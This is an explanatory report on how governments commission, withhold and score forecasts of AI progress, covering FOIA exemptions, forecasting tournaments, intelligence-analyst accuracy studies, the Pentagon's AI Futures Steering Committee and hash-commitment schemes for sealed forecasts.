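The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and agencies normally have 20 working days to respond. The exemption most likely to matter for forecasts is the fifth, which protects internal deliberations, including opinions, recommendations and drafts that officials produced before making a decision.

Officials say the exemption helps them get candid advice, and they worry that the public could mistake a rejected draft for government policy. Critics, who have called it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption, complain that agencies can stretch it to cover almost anything. Congress responded in 2016 by requiring agencies to show that they could reasonably foresee harm from releasing a document.

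The exemption can also cover work by outsiders. Courts have often treated a paid consultant's report as internal if the consultant was working much as an employee would. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend this to Native American tribes that had advised the government on dividing river water, because the tribes were seeking some of the water. A requester might make the same argument about a forecast of rapid AI progress from a supplier that also sells AI systems to the government, although ordinary commercial interests may not be enough to defeat the exemption.

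NIST could argue that its red-teaming report was a draft that senior officials never approved. A requester could answer that the 139 results are facts, and that agencies generally have to release facts they can separate from opinions. NIST might then use a different exemption to protect the companies' confidential information. A request for only the part about the vague risk categories would avoid most of that argument.

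The draft of *Global Trends* would be harder to get. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency could withhold draft opinions on how a proposed rule would affect endangered species, even though they turned out to be its last opinions on that version of the rule. ODNI could make the same argument for withholding a draft it rejected. If the draft mentions intelligence sources or methods, another law protects those.

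The protection for deliberations ends once a record is 25 years old. If nobody releases the draft earlier, a requester could ask for it in 2050, after the 15 to 20 years it was meant to cover.

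## Forecasting for intelligence agencies: public tournaments and secret estimates

Intelligence agencies have been most willing to publish forecasts that outsiders made from public information. In 2017, ODNI's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), released millions of forecasts about world events that it had collected in a forecasting tournament, and anyone can score them. Agencies usually keep the accuracy of their own analysts secret, although a Canadian study is a notable exception. ODNI may also be able to keep its last *Global Trends* draft secret until 2050.

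### The IARPA tournament

IARPA wanted to know how best to collect and combine many people's judgements about events that happen only once. From 2011 to 2015 it paid five university-based teams to compete. IARPA set the questions, and Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues report in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* that there were more than 500 over the four years. Each team had to submit a forecast for every open question every day, using whatever method it liked.

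*Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by members of one team, the Good Judgment Project, gives an example. On 9 September 2011 IARPA asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Vladimir Putin announced 15 days later that he would run, and he took office on 7 May 2012. Suppose a forecaster gave Putin 60% until the announcement and 95% afterwards, and the question stayed open until the inauguration. The Brier score would be 0.16 for each of the first 15 days and 0.0025 for each of the other 226, an average of 0.012. Daily scoring rewards people who update quickly, which is useful to an agency, but a very good score can come mostly from days when the answer was nearly obvious.

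The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, eliminated the other four teams from the tournament after the second year. Its superforecasters were at least a third more accurate than the other research teams, according to an *Economist* article copied into the forum thread *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers and colleagues, also found that accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate, based on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Open-minded people with high cognitive ability and good political knowledge did better, as did people who had training in probability or worked in teams that shared information. This consistency gives governments some reason to choose a forecasting supplier by its past scores.

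The claim that the volunteers beat professional intelligence analysts is less certain. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) cites a newspaper column reporting that methods from the $5-million-a-year tournament had produced better forecasts than the intelligence community, which costs billions. Outsiders can't check this because the analysts' scores are secret, and Tetlock and Mellers had an interest in the result.

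Stastny and Lehner, in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), made a more open comparison between forecasts in US intelligence reports and those of a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where users trade on what will happen. Because the reports gave their forecasts in words, analysts who hadn't written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. The market was more accurate than these estimates. But the readers also gave their own forecasts, and the ones they made after reading the reports were marginally more accurate than the market's. The reports may have been more useful than their implied probabilities suggested, or the readers may have been good forecasters.

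On 28 April 2017, IARPA (2017) announced that the Good Judgment Project's data was available from a public archive at Harvard. Researchers can use it to check the tournament's findings, including that the average forecast of the people with the best records beats individual forecasters. Releasing the data posed little risk to IARPA, because the tournament was over and the volunteers had no access to secret intelligence. But the data is of limited use for judging AI forecasts, because the questions were mostly about subjects such as elections, negotiations, pandemics and the economy.

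### Foretell, INFER and RAND's closed archive

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran a public forecasting site called Foretell as a pilot project. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), CSET began with three scenarios for the AI industry and for tensions between the United States and China over technology.

Foretell's designers were trying to solve what Tetlock calls the "rigour-relevance trade-off". Officials want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but nobody can score an answer to that. A forecast of whether China will seize a particular island by a particular date can be scored, but officials may not care much about that island. Foretell therefore broke each big question into a cluster of small ones and connected them with conditional probabilities.

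Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that the American and Chinese AI industries are splitting apart. They think the number of joint research papers has a 60% chance of falling by a fifth next year if the split is happening, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the number does fall by a fifth, the probability of a split rises to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 75%.

A crowd can forecast the number of papers, and anyone can later score that forecast. The 60% and 20% are harder to check, because people may never agree on whether there was a split. If the right figures were 40% and 30%, the same news would raise the probability only to 57%. The method gives officials a more relevant answer, but it depends partly on judgements that can't be scored.

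The site changed hands twice:

| Period | Name | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to January 2022 | Foretell | CSET |
| January 2022 to February 2024 | INFER | The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), with the software company Cultivate Labs |
| February 2024 until it closed | INFER, then the RAND Forecasting Initiative | RAND, with Cultivate Labs |

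CSET describes INFER as a programme to support US government policy decisions. ARLIS is a Defense Department research centre, so the platform moved much closer to government in 2022. Its organisers worked with US officials to choose topics, such as which countries would lead in AI research, microelectronics and software, and which would have the skilled people they needed. It is unclear which agencies paid for which questions, so individual forecasts are hard to classify as commissioned or not.

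ARLIS's chief scientist, Russell (2022), invited Foretell's users to move to a site called "INFER Public". The name suggests that officials had, or would have, a separate site. RAND describes only the public programme in its archive. If officials did make forecasts elsewhere, the published scores don't include them.

After taking over the programme, RAND (2024) wrote in its review of the year that it wanted to build the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on critical US policy questions. The programme has since ended, and RAND has replaced the site with a permanent read-only archive. The archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, 298 of which have scores.

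RAND has kept the resolution of each scored question and a record of how the crowd's forecast changed while the question was open. To see why the whole record matters, suppose the crowd had 100 days to forecast whether a Chinese company would release a model that beat the best American one on a named test. The crowd put the probability at 10% for the first 60 days, 30% for the next 30 and 80% for the last ten, and a Chinese company did release such a model.

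| Part of the period | Crowd forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–60 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Days 61–90 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Days 91–100 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Average over 100 days | | 0.64 |

The crowd's forecast was 10% two months before the end, 30% a month before, and 80% at the end. Someone who saw only the final forecast would think the crowd had done well, but an official who needed two months' warning would have had only the 10% forecast.

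RAND's leaderboards rank people by relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with others on the same questions. This is fair to people who chose hard questions, but a high rank doesn't show that a forecaster was accurate, because someone would rank first even if the whole group were badly wrong about AI.

The other 111 questions have no scores in the archive. The organisers may have cancelled some, and others may still have been open when the site closed. Closure is a particular risk for AI forecasts because many important questions are about 2030 or later, and a forecasting programme may not last that long. RAND counts 183,752 written rationales but doesn't list them among the material it has preserved. Without them, a reader may not be able to tell why a forecast was wrong.

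### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government has a similar site but does not publish the forecasts. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose probability scale the NCSC uses, runs the site, called Cosmic Bazaar. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies compete on it to predict events. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 took part regularly.

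Users may draw only on public information, and the site is unclassified, so they can log in from home. They are also anonymous to each other, so a junior data scientist can contradict an ambassador. They state probabilities as numbers, whereas formal British assessments use words such as "unlikely". The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* defends the words as a way to stop readers from thinking a judgement is more precise than it is.

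Outsiders know very little about Cosmic Bazaar's accuracy. Charlie Edwards, who trains British intelligence analysts, told *The Economist* that the top 20 or so competitors were "incredibly accurate", but the article includes no Brier scores. Even if 200 competitors were equally skilled, the top 20 would still look good after a few dozen questions by luck. Officials could test for skill by checking whether the same people stayed near the top the following year. The IARPA results suggest that many would.

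*The Economist* reports one success. In October 2020, the answers to a question about Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought, and this proved correct. However, officials would be more likely to tell a journalist about a success like this than about a failure.

A better test began in February 2023, when INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their users identical questions, including some about AI. Anyone could join INFER, but Cosmic Bazaar, the British site, was open only to officials and had 2,000 forecasters by then. Scores on the shared questions would therefore show which group was better at forecasting AI. The organisers planned to compare the two groups' forecasts and look for early warnings, but they didn't promise to publish the comparison.

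### The Canadian study

The best public evidence on how well professional analysts forecast exists because of Alan Barnes, who managed a group of analysts covering the Middle East and Africa in the Privy Council Office, the department in Ottawa that supports Canada's prime minister. Barnes gave his analysts a fixed set of probability words and recorded the numerical probability each one stood for. He had also begun tracking whether the forecast events happened, so no outsider had to persuade the agency to open its files. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, recalls in an article for Policy Options that he met Barnes at about that time and offered to do the statistics.

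The final reports left out the numbers, so readers could misjudge how likely an event was. In 1961 American military planners thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. Barnes's method lets a manager score the forecast afterwards, but it doesn't stop a reader from making the same mistake as Kennedy.

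In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) reviewed reports from March 2005 to December 2011. They first separated forecasts from other judgements, such as explanations of past events. Each forecast needed a numerical probability, from 0 to 10 out of 10. One edited example gives a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. If a forecast had no deadline, they inferred one from the period the report covered. Subject experts then established what had happened.

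About 16% of the forecasts had no number because the analyst used a word like "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. That left 1,514 forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.074.

To see how good this is, it helps to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

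0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The uncertainty term is the score someone would have got by giving every event the same probability, the share of all the events that happened. Discrimination measures how well the analysts separated events that happened from those that didn't. Their discrimination removed about 76% of the uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. Calibration error measures whether, for instance, events the analysts called 75% likely happened 75% of the time.

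By a simpler measure, 94% of the forecasts gave events that happened a probability above 50% and events that didn't happen a probability below 50%. Mandel and Barnes also checked whether leaving out cases that were hard to score had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. The average score rose to 0.090 when they included ambiguous outcomes with partial scores, and to 0.097 when they treated every "could" or "might" as 50%, but both are still good scores.

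The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. This underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to caution, since an analyst who was wrong on an important question would be held accountable.

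They also tested a correction that makes each probability more extreme. It replaces a forecast *f* with

*f*ᵃ ÷ (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

where *a* is a number chosen to fit the data. The best value was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and 25% into about 8%. The typical gap between forecast and frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They picked the value of *a* using the same forecasts they then corrected, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

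The forecasts came from Barnes's own division, so he had an interest in a good result, and outsiders can't check the coding because the reports are secret. Mandel and Barnes (2017) provide some reassurance in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They extracted 3,622 forecasts and could translate the analysts' words into numbers for 2,013 of them, which were again accurate and underconfident. But they had to leave out the other 44%, which shows how much intelligence writing can't be scored even when researchers have full access to it.

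Few other agencies have tried anything similar. Mandel and Irwin write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good their forecasts are.

### Why AI forecasts may be less accurate

Tetlock and Mellers point out that 59% of the Canadian analysts' forecasts looked less than six months ahead, and 96% less than a year. Tetlock's political experts, who did much worse, had often looked five years ahead or more. The best teams in the IARPA tournament had scores similar to the Canadians' over similar periods, so the short horizon may explain much of the difference between the Canadians and Tetlock's experts.

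Many of the questions may also have been easy. More than half the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were right and were certain or nearly certain. The remaining forecasts must have averaged at least 0.14. Coders rated the difficulty of each question after they knew the answer, and Tetlock and Mellers warn that hindsight can make a hard question look easy.

An analyst who is asked whether two countries will go to war in the next six months can start from the fact that countries rarely do. An analyst who is asked when an AI system will first be able to run a cyberattack unaided has no such base rate. The status quo is also a much worse guide to AI forecasts, because AI capabilities change within months while most governments and borders don't.

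The outcomes of AI questions are also closely linked. Forecasts about Lebanon and Sudan can fail for separate reasons, so 1,500 such forecasts provide a lot of evidence about an analyst. If AI progress suddenly speeds up, forecasts about mathematics, programming and cyberattacks may all be too low. A client might therefore learn little more about a forecaster from fifty resolved AI questions from one year than from five.

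The correction for underconfidence could make AI forecasts less accurate. Benjamin Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, and the correction would have lowered that to about 0.3%. Mandel and Barnes never proposed it for AI, but a government might apply it to all its analysts' forecasts. It works only if the new forecasts have the same bias as the old ones, and forecasts of AI progress have often been too low.

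Some of the Canadian result probably carries over. Analysts who must commit to a number and know that someone will check it have good reason to think carefully, whatever the subject. Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted most benchmark scores fairly well about a year ahead. An intelligence agency might do equally well on such questions, but that would be little evidence of how accurate its forecasts for 2035 are.

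Tetlock and Mellers have a more basic objection to relying on scores. The Brier score treats predicting too much and predicting too little as equally bad, although governments do not. They imagine an analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict the Third World War. An agency could likewise have an excellent average score for its AI forecasts and still fail to warn ministers about the development they most needed to prepare for.

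### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The requirement is in Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) contains an unofficial copy of the text.

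The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other named members are the second-ranking officers of the five military services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add representatives from elsewhere in the department.

The committee must propose policies for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and consider how commanders would keep control of such systems. It must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons. It must also assess where adversaries' AI is heading and how the United States could defend itself. Officials are doing this work themselves, and would be commissioning a forecast only if they paid an outside group for one.

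The deputy secretary must report to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. This is a firmer commitment than any in DSIT's contract with RAND Europe, which lets the department publish nothing. But Congress set no deadline for publication, and the Pentagon can put its most specific forecasts in the annex.

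Congress didn't require probabilities either, and it left AGI undefined. Senator Mike Rounds's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across "most cognitive tasks", but Congress dropped this definition from the final law. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used a definition from IBM that requires AI to match people at *any* task. A system that could do most office work but not all of it might meet the bill's definition but would fail IBM's. If the committee forecasts AGI by 2030 without choosing a definition, readers won't be able to agree on whether the forecast was right.

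In a letter of 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks suggested that the committee examine how well the United States can predict the abilities of Chinese AI models before their release, and asked for a briefing within 60 days (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wrote that DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community. Officials could answer his question by recording probabilities before each major Chinese release and scoring them afterwards.

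It isn't clear how much the committee has done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June 2026 showing that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met. The law doesn't require the department to announce either, so both may have happened. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and since it has to meet only once every three months, it may have met just three or four times before the report is due. Its legal mandate ends on 31 December 2027, so someone else will have to check any forecast it makes for 2030.

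## How confidential forecasts can still be checked

If the Pentagon puts its AI forecasts in a classified annex, the public could still learn later how accurate they were, provided the department decides what it will release before the outcomes are known. A client that decides afterward can make a poor forecaster look good by releasing only the favorable results.

Suppose a group makes 20 forecasts of 70% each, and 10 of the events happen. Each success scores 0.09 and each failure 0.49, so the average Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the client releases all 10 successes but only two of the failures, the average for the released forecasts is (10 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49) ÷ 12, or about 0.16.

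The selection also makes an overconfident group look too cautious to readers. Only half of the group's 70% forecasts came true, but 83% of the published ones did.

Judging forecasters on selected cases can also make a good one look bad. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that Congress is most likely to hold hearings when US intelligence agencies miss something, as it did after the Arab Spring. An agency that keeps no record of its overall accuracy has little evidence to defend itself with.

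Several methods limit this kind of selection, though a determined client could get round any of them:

| Method | What it protects | What it proves | What it costs | How a client could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of questions | The answers | How many forecasts there should be | Shows what worries the client | Add easy questions or leave out awkward ones |
| Release after a fixed delay | Everything, until the date | The whole record, eventually | A long wait | Move forecasts into documents the rule doesn't cover |
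| Redacted version | Sources and reasoning | The score of each visible forecast | Readers can't see why a forecast failed | Call the failures sensitive |
| Independent scorer | The forecasts themselves | The average score, if the scorer is honest | Staff time and security clearances | Hide part of the record or block the scorer's report |
| Published hash | The file, until release | That nobody has changed the file since that date | Almost nothing | Never release the file |

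### A public list of questions

The client publishes each question's wording, deadline and test before the group answers, and keeps the probabilities secret. If it later releases 12 of 20 forecasts, everyone can see that eight are missing. A register of government studies would show only that a report existed, not how many forecasts it contained.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses a public list to test AI forecasting systems. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. All the systems get the same questions, and no system has access to the others' answers before submitting its own. The same arrangement would suit the EU's proposed pool of company forecasts.

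Sometimes the question is as sensitive as the answer. Publishing a question about whether AI will find a flaw in a particular reactor's control software would show attackers where to look. The client could list that entry as "withheld", which would at least keep the number of questions accurate.

Padding is harder to prevent. If the client in the example added 20 questions with obvious answers, and the group gave each correct answer a 99% probability, its average Brier score would fall from 0.29 to 0.145. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov deal with this by subtracting each system's Brier score from the betting market's. A system that copies the market gets zero, and easy questions add almost nothing because the market gets them right too. For AI questions without a market, a government could instead use the median forecast of a public panel such as LEAP.

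### Release after a fixed delay

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes its staff's economic forecasts after a delay. Before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, the staff project growth, inflation and unemployment in a confidential document called the Tealbook, formerly the Greenbook. The projections become public after five years "by rule", according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*. The staff originally marked the files "Restricted FR", but the Philadelphia Fed's *PDF Data Set from the Board of Governors* now includes projections going back to 1966. Anyone can compare the staff's accuracy with that of private forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed lists as one use of the data.

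The rule works because no official decides, after seeing what happened, whether to publish a particular forecast. But it covers only a named document. Chang and Levinson studied other forecasts that the Fed's staff made between Greenbooks to account for new data. A ministry could avoid a similar rule by asking for its forecasts in a slide deck instead.

Five years is also too long to wait to publish AI forecasts. Under the Fed's rule, a forecast from December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, would only be coming out now. Counting the delay from the forecast's deadline would make more sense. A forecast about the end of 2028 could then come out in mid-2029, while the officials who bought it might still be deciding whether to hire the same group again.

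### A redacted version with dates and probabilities

Suppose a secret report gives a 40% chance that an AI model will pass a named hacking test by 31 December 2028, and explains the estimate using a company's unpublished results. The client could publish the forecast and withhold the explanation. Readers could then score the forecast, but if it scored poorly, they wouldn't know whether the evidence or the reasoning was at fault.

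The US government did something similar with its 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, publishing the key judgements without the secret evidence. Some covered when Iran had stopped its weapons work and whether it had restarted. Another was a forecast that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. That forecast includes a date range and a probability word, but if Iran didn't make the uranium, people can still argue about whether it was able to.

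A redacted forecast needs to keep its date so that it can be checked later. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare two invented forecasts about Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. One says he will "likely" lose power "soon", and the other says he will likely lose it by 31 December 2015. Assad fell in December 2024, so the dated forecast clearly failed, and if "likely" means 65%, its Brier score is 0.42. Readers could still disagree about whether the undated forecast was right, because that depends on whether ten years counts as "soon".

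A client can use redaction to hide its failures by calling them sensitive. To prevent this, it should decide what to redact before it knows the outcomes, and leave a numbered gap wherever it removes a whole forecast. RAND Europe's infrastructure contract calls for a redacted version but includes neither rule.

### An independent scorer

A government can have confidential forecasts checked by showing the full record to an outsider with the right security clearance. The outsider decides which events happened, scores the forecasts, and publishes the number of forecasts and their average score, but not the forecasts themselves. Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian analysts came close to this, except that Barnes managed the analysts and so was not an outsider.

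Even a secret forecasting record can support a useful public argument if the scorer explains the method. Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compared US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, using 99 forecasts from 41 reports. The market ran on a classified network, so outsiders couldn't repeat the work. But Stastny and Lehner had published their method, so David Mandel could argue in a reply, *Too soon to tell*, that nobody could yet conclude that the market was more accurate than the reports.

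Forecasters can also score themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario they had helped to write and found that progress on measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario described. They later raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in. Readers can check both the scenario and the grading, whereas they would have to trust the forecasters if the forecast were secret.

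Agencies haven't been keen on scoring forecasts for accuracy. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people in US intelligence preferred to review each other's analysis critically. Lehner et al. argue that experts in other fields who relied only on such reviews often drew the wrong lessons.

The work involved is a weak reason not to check forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts log each important estimate in a database when they submit a report, with a reminder to record the outcome at the deadline. A former official had guessed that nearly 20 years of US estimates contained at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up if each checked one judgement a day. It would take at least five people if they had weekends off. A commission with 20 forecasts might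 need a few days of one person's time.

Twenty forecasts don't prove much. Suppose a group's probabilities are always exactly right and differ from the market's by 15 percentage points. Its expected advantage is 0.15², or 0.0225. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, a scorer would need about 275 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, and more if the outcomes tend to move together, as AI outcomes do. The scorer should also compare groups only on similar questions, because a perfect forecaster would average 0.25 on coin flips but 0.07 on whether the top card in a shuffled pack is an ace.

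A client could still show the scorer only part of the record, or use its control over publication to stop the score from being published. To prevent this, the contract would have to give the scorer the complete list of forecasts and the right to publish the score without the client's approval.

### A hash now and the file later

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

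A group that thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI model will pass a certain test by the end of 2028 could use a hash like this:

1. It writes the question, the test, the deadline and "30%" in a file.
2. It adds a long random value and keeps a copy.
3. It calculates the hash of the file and the random value together, and posts it on an independent website that records the date.
4. In January 2029 it publishes the file and the random value.
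5. Anyone can recalculate the hash. If it matches, the group really did write 30% before the deadline.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. In *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on the privacy of transport data, the commitment is H(*r*‖*m*), the hash of a random value *r* followed by the message *m*. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) applies commitments to AI audits, where they stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then using another. It requires a commitment to be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the message, and binding, so that the sender can't later open it as a different message.

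The random value prevents people from working out the forecast from its hash. If the question is public and the answer is a whole percentage, there are only 101 possible files without a random value, and anyone could hash them all in a fraction of a second to see which one matched. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add 32 random bytes, which can take about 10⁷⁷ different values, far too many to try.

A published hash commits a forecaster to one forecast only if the forecaster can't make different files with the same hash. Kelsey and Kohno (2006) described how a fake prophet could publish one hash and later reveal a matching file containing whichever prediction had come true. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) did this with a PlayStation 3 in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. They announced that they knew the winner and published a hash made with the old MD5 function,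 but they had made 12 files with that hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. They admitted this in the same announcement, but they could have waited for the election, released the Obama file and deleted the rest.

The best real example of hashed forecasts comes from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) wanted to show that they could predict when financial bubbles would end, without being accused of moving the market. They published hashes of three forecasts in November 2009 and added a fourth in December. They first used MD5, but four days later they added hashes from a safer function because of concern that MD5 was weak. They promised to release every forecast, good or bad, and did so in May 2010. By their own assessment, Brazil's stock index and gold had changed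 course within the predicted periods, a bond index had changed course just before the forecast came out, and cotton hadn't clearly changed course.

Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, repeated this with forecasts for 27 assets in one file, which they released on the promised day. Using one file instead of 27 meant they couldn't reveal only the successful forecasts. But the hash couldn't be used to judge whether the forecasts were right. The team hadn't defined success precisely beforehand, and scored its own forecasts in a way it called "somewhat subjective".

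A hash published in January 2024 would have let GO-Science prove later that it had already written its turning points for 2025, without revealing them at the time.

AI companies already use hashes for other kinds of secrets. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an Anthropic model had found thousands of serious software flaws, over 99% of them still unfixed. They published hashes of some of the details and promised to release the underlying documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the affected party. But if outsiders don't know when Anthropic reported a flaw, they can't tell when the release is overdue.

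Even with a clear deadline, a hash can't force anyone to release a file. *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles* (2024) describes a procedure in which the sender has to hand over both the message and the random value. Nobody else can recover them from the hash, which is also why the forecast stayed secret. A client that regrets a forecast can refuse to hand them over, or claim to have lost the random value. It could also publish hashes of ten files with different forecasts and open only the best, unless it has stated in advance which one is official.

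But a refusal would at least be visible. Someone making a freedom of information request could cite the hash to request that exact file, and the department would find it awkward to deny having it. To reassure people further, a client could leave a copy with an auditor, who would release it on the agreed date. Time-lock puzzles, which anyone can open after a set amount of computing, would remove the need for an auditor, but it's hard to set one for 2030 without knowing how fast computers will be by then.

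Clients may eventually be able to prove a score without releasing the forecasts. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023), a paper in economic theory, describes a scheme in which someone commits to a secret and later proves a statement about it without revealing it. In principle, a client could prove that its 20 sealed forecasts had an average score of 0.29. People would still have to agree on what had happened, which the mathematics can't determine.

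### Forecasts that change events

A possible objection is that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a government announces a 60% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital network by 2028. Hospitals improve their defences, no such attack occurs, and the forecast scores 0.36, even though it was useful and may have been right when it was made. Officials could also bring about the event they predict. If they forecast that a rival country will build AGI by 2029, they may win funding for a race that speeds up development in both countries.

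Keeping the forecast sealed until its deadline stops outsiders from reacting to it, but the client can still act on it and presumably intends to. A conditional forecast handles this better. The group might put the probability at 60% if hospitals keep their security spending the same and 25% if they double it, and the scorer would count only the forecast whose condition was met. The Fed's staff similarly base their projections on an assumed path for interest rates.

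The objection is weaker for forecasts of what AI can do than for forecasts of harm. Better hospital defences don't affect whether a model passes a laboratory hacking test, and a company is unlikely to change its training plans because a ministry expects a benchmark score of 80%.

### Softer estimates

Forecasters might also give more cautious probabilities if they know that someone will score them. Honest forecasts get the best expected Brier score, but making a forecast slightly more cautious barely worsens that score.

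Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that if the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). A forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 80% but says 75% therefore adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected score. That penalty is too small to deter someone who is worried about angering a minister.

The objection is partly right, but blame is more likely than scoring to make analysts soften their forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that agencies get blamed for both missed events and false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the outcome. They want the political parties to agree beforehand on how to measure accuracy. An analyst with 200 scored forecasts can point to the other 199 after a bad miss, and so is less likely to be remembered only for it.

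A client can reduce the pressure by publishing one score for the whole group instead of one for each person. If the forecasters still soften their estimates, the client will need the scores to notice that events they call 60% likely keep happening 80% of the time.
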